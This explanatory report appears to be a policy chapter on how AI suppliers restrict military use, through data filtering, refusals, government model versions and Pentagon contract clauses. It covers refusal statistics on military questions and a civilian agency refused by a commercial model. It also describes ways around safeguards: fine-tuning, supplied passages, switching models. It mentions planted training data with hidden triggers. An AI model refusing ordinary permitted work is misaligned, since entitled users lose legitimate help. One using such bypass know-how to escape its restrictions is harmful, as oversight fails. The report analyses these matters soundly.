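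The air force does not need to retrain a filtered model to recover what filtering removed. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that online search can restore missing capabilities in the same way. Circuit breaking blocked answers drawn from a supplied passage, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

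This weakness could be useful when the supplier hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The civilian and military versions could then be the same filtered model, with only the military version connected to the database. This would be much cheaper than training two models, but it works only while the supplier controls access to the database and the customer has no equivalent of its own.

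Filters that discard whole documents also miss stray sentences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards.

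A person or program still has to label the unwanted text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies this as the critical difficulty at scale. It proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the weights during training and then removing that part. Researchers found that a related method still worked when they had identified only half of the harmful samples. In principle, a company could get both versions from one training run by deleting that part of the weights for the public and keeping it for an approved customer.

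### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove cyberattack skills from a much larger, commercial model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company took cyberattack material out of the model's training to limit misuse of the open-weight release. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into general training text and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a training program rewards success. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

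Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with a test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
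| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points, from 33.3 to 90.5. With the removal, the score was 81.0, so the removal undid about a sixth of the gain. An attacker with a list of flaws to try would still succeed with about four out of five. The result looks better for Moonshot as a failure rate, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

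The filtering probably had a small effect partly because it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a product. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and the company filtered only the data it added, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Filtering K3's original training data as well might have achieved more, but it would have meant retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion weights.

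Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. But one company's restraint has limited effect, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by British and American government evaluators, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

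### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A particular fact about a virus appears in relatively few documents, which share a vocabulary that a filter can recognise. A model that has read none of them will have difficulty deducing the fact from unrelated text. Hacking, however, builds on ordinary programming, which also requires a model to read code, spot mistaken assumptions and correct what it writes. Moonshot could remove the security exercises, but removing the rest of the programming training would have ruined the product.

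O'Brien and colleagues similarly think filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxic language, where other teams' filtering experiments had disappointing results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering can work even on a subject as large as medicine. Rathi and Radford removed most of it from their models because a classifier can recognise medical text.

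The same reasoning applies to the steps of targeting. A civilian developer could filter out the data needed to choose a weapon, but not the general skill needed to rank targets. If the developer also deleted military doctrine, a staff officer could attach the relevant manual to the request. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack their own data, such as criminals and small armed groups, and will do much less to limit a defence ministry.

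### Refusals and the government version

Training a model to refuse some requests costs far less than building separate civilian and military versions, and the supplier can still offer the full capability to customers it approves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives the example of the consumer version of ChatGPT, which declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

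Armed forces regard many such refusals as a defect. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Rates of outright rejection reached 98.2%, and rates of evasive answers ranged from zero to 21.3%. The paper considers many of these questions legitimate and argues for deeper military training to eliminate refusals. A supplier that wants to keep its public product out of combat might take the same scores as evidence that its training had worked.

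Training a civilian version to refuse military requests offers little lasting protection if the model is open-weight, because further training can undo the refusals. Building separate versions makes more sense when the supplier keeps the weights, or gives a less restricted version only to customers it has vetted.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models built for agencies that work with classified material and available only to people in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models, launched that June, could run in top secret environments. Anthropic says they "refuse less" when handling classified information and are better at defence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data, but it gives no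 figures for these differences. It also says the models went through the same safety testing as other Claude models.

In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The court describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude: the model's training, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The second layer is weaker in Claude Gov, where monitoring can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the results.

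Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court calls these limits purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic had thus built a more willing version of its model without building its two firmest limits into it. Training the model to refuse those two uses would be difficult, because a request to match names across two databases looks much the same whether the names belong to foreigners or Americans. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless for foreign intelligence work.

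A government version also creates recurring work. The court notes that a supplier cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software but has to train a new one and replace the old one completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before anyone may use it in operations. If testing takes long enough, the military customer will be using an older model than the public.

### When a civilian agency meets the refusals

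Dividing customers into military and civilian left at least one civilian agency with the wrong version. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Such refusals are unsurprising because people who investigate dangerous infections have good reasons to ask about subjects on which a public model is cautious. A model that receives only the text of a request can't confirm that the person asking works in a government laboratory.

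The Trump administration's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in the case against Anthropic. The court was not persuaded, finding that Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The record contained no indication that the agency considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was dissatisfied with the solution.

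A supplier therefore has to plan for civilian customers who need the less restricted version. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. This makes refusals like those the CDC encountered less likely. But once congressional staff can use a model built for intelligence agencies, the supplier can no longer treat it as a military version, and many more people have access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

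### The disputed text on "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted a special version from OpenAI. The contract papers that The Intercept sued to obtain include an updated agreement numbered P00003. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which are national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The text does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

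Both parties deny that this wording is in force. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

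The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow.

The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's denial is specific, but neither party gave The Intercept the final text. The 27 February contract for classified networks has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. The heading suggests that the deal still included some kind of special version.

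Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That may be right, but the phrase could also mean something narrower. A model can be trained to refuse very little while filters around it still block some requests, and OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack on the classified networks. A refusal rate also depends on what the model is asked. A model that never refuses questions about aircraft maintenance could still refuse every request to select a target, and "minimal" does not specify which kind of request is meant.

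### Training military systems apart from commercial ones

Khlaaf had already argued that armed forces may need to stop building on commercial models altogether. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) begin by complaining that policy debates dwell on whether AI might help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces are using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and mistakes in these uses already kill people.

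Khlaaf and colleagues base their argument about targeting on the personal data in general-purpose models. Companies train these models on text and images that include private individuals' details, some copied from the web and some bought from data brokers. An army can use this information to find people, much as advertisers use it to find customers. Khlaaf and colleagues point to Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza and that relied on personal information to produce error-prone predictions. They acknowledge that none of these was a general-purpose model, but present them as a warning of what could follow if commercial models, which already contain personal data, were used for the same work. People in the supplier's own country would also be at risk, because a hostile state can use the same commercial model against those whose data went into it.

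A separate argument concerns security. Khlaaf and colleagues note that an attacker can plant material on websites that a developer will later copy into its training data, or corrupt the human ratings that shape a model's answers. Such tampering may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it. Military engineers normally guard against sabotage by documenting every component and everyone who worked on it, a practice called traceability, but no developer can document a large part of the web that way.

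Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models. They recommend studying whether purely military models are feasible and more accurate. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract training data by studying the models' answers.

Separate models would do more to address the security problem than to protect personal data. If an army trained its own model, the commercial one would still contain millions of people's details, and a foreign intelligence service could still query it. To prevent that, companies would have to remove these details from commercial training data. In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that no method reliably kept such data from contributing to military capabilities. Later filtering experiments are more promising, but they dealt with biology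 and medicine, whereas names and addresses appear in all kinds of documents. Even if a model contained no personal data, an army could give it a list of people's details bought from a data broker, just as a user can give a filtered model the missing biology.

Cost is a further obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, and the team says that other open models of similar size are more capable. At six calculations per weight per token, that training comes to about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. As an illustration, a military model with 200 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 800 times as many. This excludes post-training, which Moonshot expanded substantially for K3.1 Pro. A company can spread such costs over its commercial customers, but a ministry would have to pay them alone, and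 pay again when the next commercial generation overtook its model.

A rich state might accept the expense, but it would still need text to train on. If the laboratory used only documents whose origin it could trace, it would lose much of the material from which models learn languages, programming and general knowledge. If it copied the web, it would take in the same personal data and planted material as other developers. EdgeRunner's military model does not solve this problem, because the company started with OpenAI's published weights and inherited whatever OpenAI's training data contained.

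Separate training is much more practical for a small system with one job, such as recognising vehicles from a drone, because the laboratory does not need a general-purpose model. It can collect its own pictures, record who labelled them and train the system at modest cost.

### Keeping commercial models replaceable

The Pentagon has taken a cheaper route to independence by using several commercial models and making them interchangeable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) sets out a design of this kind. Requests first pass through state-owned software that records where the data came from and chooses a model. The model returns its analysis in a standard format, so the rest of the system doesn't depend on one supplier's product. Another state-owned layer checks the result against military rules, and a human must approve any action with serious consequences.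 The system logs which model it used so officials can investigate mistakes or return to an earlier version.

The design is purely conceptual and has not been tested experimentally. It also assumes that changing models is manageable. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the software company Palantir called swapping models "simple", but the magazine added that it appeared quick "on paper", and the Pentagon had allowed six months to phase Claude out. Models make different mistakes and respond differently to the same instructions, so users would have to retest each task even if the replacement fitted the standard format perfectly.

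The Pentagon is nevertheless moving in this direction. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, said in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, the department promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". An Oracle executive told Nextgov/FCW that, for the same reason, defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their systems connect more easily, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). PYMNTS reports that, according to industry participants, admitting an AI system to classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or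 more.

Interchangeable models do not address the concerns in *Mind the Gap*, because the Pentagon would depend on several bodies of training data that it cannot trace instead of one. Interchangeable models also weaken every restriction that a supplier builds into its own model. Wei and Shu want the state to control what they call refusal logic, but a refusal trained into a model's weights remains there whoever owns the surrounding software. The state can get round it by sending the request to a different model. A built-in refusal would then stop a military task only if every model on the network refused it, and the Pentagon chooses those models.

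## Writing the restriction into a contract

The Pentagon can get around a refusal trained into one model by sending the request to another. A contract clause binds the customer instead of the model, so a supplier can use it to forbid tasks that its product would otherwise perform. The customer can still take the task to a competitor, but the clause can keep the supplier's own product out of the work if the wording covers the task and the supplier has some say in how it is interpreted.

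### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained describe something closer to joint development than a software sale. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could share data, briefings and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would report on how their models performed and where they expected the technology to go, and would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics. Engineers and policy experts from all four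 companies would forecast the risks of their own products and join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulated crises.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this last task creates a conflict of interest. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, thinks the papers cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems" long before they advertised their red lines. The phrase is weak evidence by itself, because it also covers unarmed vehicles. The amendment OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 is stronger evidence, because it allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

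Unlike an ordinary software seller, a supplier in this kind of deal has staff who can see part of what the customer is doing, and it can decline to lend them for particular work. The supplier can more easily keep a promise about what its own engineers will build than one about what an army will do with the result. But the purposes in these agreements are so broad that a supplier could hardly argue that any military task falls outside them.

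### Why the type of contract matters

The US government makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses and a default procedure for disputes. An "other transaction" agreement is outside those rules and contains only what the two sides negotiate. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, and that press reports suggest the same of other AI deals.

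| How the model reaches the armed forces | Where the rules come from | What a supplier can do if it thinks the government has broken a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | The FAR and the Contract Disputes Act | Usually keep performing and claim afterwards, normally for money |
| "Other transaction" agreement | The text the parties negotiated | Whatever that text provides, which may be very little |
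| Through a prime contractor or another firm's platform | A commercial agreement between the developer and that firm, plus the firm's own government contract | Possibly only complain to the firm in the middle |

Unlike a commercial customer, the government can also end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. The FAR balances these powers with protections for the contractor, but an "other transaction" agreement has such protections only if the parties include them.

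OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". That is doubtful under an ordinary procurement contract, where the contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI may be right if this is an "other transaction" agreement and the text grants that right, but it has neither published that part nor identified the type of contract. The document of 27 February amends the 2025 paperwork, so the contract is most likely an "other transaction" agreement.

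A supplier negotiating such an agreement therefore has to write its own disputes procedure, including who decides and how quickly. It should also ask for the contested use to stop until the dispute is decided, because a later ruling cannot undo an air strike. The contract language OpenAI has published does not require such a pause.

A model can also reach the military through another firm's platform. Claude, for example, reached classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir. Tillipman points out that in such cases the terms the developer agreed with the government may be only some of the terms that govern the model's use. A developer that wants its restriction to apply on such a platform needs to include it in its agreement with the platform's owner and require the owner to repeat it in the contract with the government.

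### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) sent a new AI strategy to its senior leaders and combatant commanders. Defense One (2026) quotes its instruction to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Defense One takes this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that governs force in general, with no stricter rule for machines. In the same memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this phrase can reasonably cover the filters and refusals that suppliers build into their models, as well as contract terms.

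A clause of this kind permits whatever the law permits, so it is loosest where the law restricts least. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* finds significant gaps in the law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic wanted limits. The clause also doesn't specify who judges what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers do so first, often for operations that outsiders can't examine.

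### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic wanted to explicitly prohibit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed them. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, writes that the administration accepted the company's usage restrictions when it awarded the 2025 contract. Tillipman reports that, according to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included either as a use case.

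These descriptions are compatible, but they imply different kinds of protection. If a contract only leaves a task out of its list of permitted uses, the customer can argue that a broad listed use, such as "enhance military decision making", covers it. An explicit prohibition removes that argument. Once the January memo required "any lawful use", an omission would no longer have protected Anthropic, because the new clause would have permitted every legal use, listed or not.

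An explicit prohibition also survives a change in the law, but somebody still has to define its words. Public accounts of Anthropic's terms leave unclear how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", or whether a weapon is "fully autonomous" when an operator can stop it but usually won't. According to Tillipman, Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce the limits itself, which would have settled doubtful cases in its favour. A commander could reasonably object to planning an operation around software whose permitted uses depend on a company's later opinion.

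The two sides came closer than their public statements suggested. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected them because the department could still have set the restrictions aside when it thought this necessary. If that account is right, Anthropic had good reason to refuse, because a prohibition that the customer can suspend at its own discretion does not bind it.

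### OpenAI's limits and the word "intentionally"

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law and policy. The contract language it published bars using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not bar the model from directing it independently.

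The first version of the surveillance limit ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" and named the laws that intelligence agencies must follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, this would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers, which collect and sell such information.

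After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March 2026. It provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, including with commercially purchased personal information. The second sentence is an improvement because it closes the gap over purchased data and puts the Pentagon's interpretation in writing, which would make a narrower reading harder to defend later.

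Tillipman objects that "consistent with applicable laws" leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limit, because the Pentagon applies those laws day to day. The word "intentionally" worries her more. If an analyst searches for a foreign spy and the results include the movements of 3,000 Americans, the Pentagon can say that it did not intend to watch them. "Deliberate", in the second sentence, allows the same defence. She suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or setting rules for handling them.

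OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the company's services without a new agreement. This promise does not appear in the clause OpenAI published. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions. A supplier that relies on such a promise should get it written into the signed contract.

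The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that the contract fixes laws and policies "as they exist today". In the published language, only the reference to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifies a dated edition. The other references use phrases like "applicable law", which a reader would normally take to mean the law at the time of use. Another clause may tie them all to current versions, but OpenAI has not shown one.

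### What is known of Google's terms

Google amended its contract on 27 April 2026 to let the Pentagon run Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Neither side has published the text. The fullest quotations come from The Information, a technology news outlet, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats them. The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

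Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection under autonomous weapons. But it uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and contract lawyers choose between the two carefully. It is also unclear whether the final condition applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans with suitable human oversight.

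Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He is nearly right if the quotations from the terms are complete, but an official who ignored an agreed statement of what the system is not for could still be embarrassed by it.

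Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms, without giving their wording.

### What the Pentagon means by an autonomous weapon

OpenAI's limit on weapons refers to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and Google's word "appropriate" echoes it. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the current definitions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

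A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. A drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain type is therefore autonomous, because it chooses its own targets.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) to correct the common belief that it does. Besides its rule on "appropriate" human judgment, the directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this review. The deputy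 secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

These rules leave out several things that a supplier might care about. The directive exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets but an operator decides which to attack. The definition sets no minimum time for that decision, so an officer who approves 80 suggested targets in an hour has still selected them, although reviewers might question whether the officer used an appropriate level of judgment. A language model that only writes a list of targets for a human to use may not be part of a weapon system.

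The definitions may not last either. Rosen notes that the directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the existing definitions need updating. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump had by then ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September. If a supplier's contract refers to "Department policy" without a date, its restriction would change with each revision.

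### A drone swarm and a file of phone locations

Two tasks show how far the wordings differ. One is turning spoken commands into digital instructions. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million prize contest for technology that lets a person control a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. OpenAI joined a team led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. OpenAI's models were to convert the commands, a use the company said was in keeping with its usage policy. The other task is analysing location data that a broker has collected from Americans' phones and sold to the government.

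The contest was separate from the classified contracts, so the table applies each wording to a task of this kind rather than to the contest. The entries are interpretations, and a court might read some of the wordings differently.

| Wording | Turning spoken commands into instructions for a drone swarm | Analysing purchased location data on Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare, no mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden if armed drones then choose whom to attack; arguable if an officer names each target | Forbidden for the population of a city; arguable for one suspect |
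| OpenAI: limits tied to law and policy, as amended in March 2026 | Probably allowed, because a person gives the order and the model does not direct the drones "independently" | Forbidden if the aim is to track Americans; arguable if they turn up in a search for foreigners |
| "Any lawful use" alone | Allowed if the weapon and the attack are lawful | Allowed wherever the law permits the purchase and the analysis |
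| Google, as reported | Probably allowed with "appropriate" human oversight | Discouraged if it amounts to mass surveillance, but Google has no veto |

Suppose an officer says, "Strike the three launchers I have marked." A person has selected the targets, so under the directive the swarm is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead says, "Search the valley and destroy any launchers you find," the drones select the targets and the swarm is autonomous. In both cases the language model turns a sentence into routes and instructions, so a supplier that wants to permit the first command and forbid the second has to write its clause in terms of the orders people may give.

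OpenAI's contract also repeats the directive's demand for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment, for both semi-autonomous and autonomous systems. This requirement applies to both commands and addresses the danger that a model will mishear "don't fire on the bridge". The plain "any lawful use" clause is weaker on this point, because deploying a weapon without the Pentagon's own tests would break Pentagon policy but not necessarily the law.

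Google instead avoided the swarm problem by leaving the contest, which a supplier can do without a contract clause. It told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, officially for lack of resources. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, citing Bloomberg, reports that internal records showed the decision followed an ethics review. But ten weeks after withdrawing, Google granted the Pentagon use of its standard models for any lawful purpose, and another contractor could try to build the same voice control with them.

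Suppose an analyst has location data for ten million phones over one month and asks the model which phones were at a foreign consulate and where their owners sleep. The stated purpose is to catch spies, but most of the people on the resulting list are innocent Americans. Anthropic's prohibition would probably cover this because of the scale. Under OpenAI's amendment, the outcome depends on whether the Pentagon intended to track Americans or only expected that it would.

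A clause restricting the model's output would be harder to get around than one restricting the purpose of its use. It could, for example, forbid using the model to link location records to an identifiable American without a court order, and require the customer to record and delete any link made by accident. A reviewer could check compliance from a log of results, without knowing what the analyst intended. Such a clause would still not cover foreigners. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of people outside the United States, which has long worried American allies.

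### Who decides when the parties disagree

Under Anthropic's approach, Anthropic would have interpreted its own prohibitions and stopped serving the customer if the customer broke them. Under OpenAI's approach, the Pentagon interprets the laws first and acts on its reading. OpenAI can object afterwards, withdraw from the contract if the terms allow, or rely on the safety stack it runs around the model. Google's reported terms leave the decision with the government and require Google to adjust its filters on request.

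Tillipman argues that the structure of OpenAI's agreement appealed to the government because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system during an operation. She also identifies an unresolved conflict in the agreement. If the safety stack blocks a lawful request, one part entitles the Pentagon to the answer and another lets OpenAI withhold it. OpenAI has not published a clause that settles which prevails. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said the government might keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the company's discretion lasts as long as its models are good enough for the Pentagon to tolerate it.

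Termination is a poor substitute for a right to stop one use. It ends permitted uses, such as work on maintenance manuals, along with prohibited ones, such as surveillance, and it comes after the prohibited use has occurred. It may also be unavailable. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told the armed forces to stop using it. A supplier could more plausibly carry out a narrower threat, such as suspending one group of users or one type of task.

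### Why the Pentagon wants one clause

The government's case begins with reliability. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump tells agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should end contracts and subcontracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

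The instruction is hard to reconcile with a supplier-run safety stack, because a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. A filter the government had approved would be acceptable, however, if "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" qualifies the whole list and not just modification. Anyone negotiating under the memorandum should ask for that approval in writing.

The other argument is about authority. Officials told Axios that the department should handle national security under the law, without a private company dictating terms. Hegseth wrote, more crudely, that American forces would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The concern is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. A supplier could also write limits much harder to sympathise with than Anthropic's,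 perhaps to protect its business in a country the United States might have to fight.

Uniform terms also have practical advantages. The Pentagon wants to switch between models, which would be difficult to do safely if each came with different forbidden tasks. An operator would have to know which supplier's model was running before using it to rank a target.

These are good arguments for having one clause, but they don't show that it has to be "any lawful use". OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which would also have produced uniformity. Reliability is a strong reason not to let suppliers cut off their technology during a battle. It is a much weaker reason to reject a prohibition that the customer agrees to in advance and a tribunal enforces, because the armed forces would know from the start what they could not do.

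### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to extend the same approach to civilian purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft released in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If a supplier's commercial terms conflicted with the clause, the clause would have taken precedence.

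The draft was less restrictive for suppliers than this implies. It did not require them to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they could apparently have kept refusals learned in training while removing the filters that enforced company policy. It also let both parties agree to revise the licence for a particular order, though few small suppliers would have had the bargaining power to secure a change.

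Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, explains that the revised licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. The customer may therefore do only what the contract describes, whereas "any lawful use" allows everything that is not forbidden. A supplier could then restrict military or police use by describing the work precisely, without having to argue over a list of prohibitions.

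PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in August but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). The clause would make prime contractors pass obligations down to whoever developed the model, and a developer that has published its weights may not know the contractor is using them.

GSA's retreat shows that the government will give up the broad licence when enough suppliers object together. The Pentagon negotiated with the AI companies one at a time, and each knew that a competitor might accept terms it refused. Altman told staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

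### Policy made by contract

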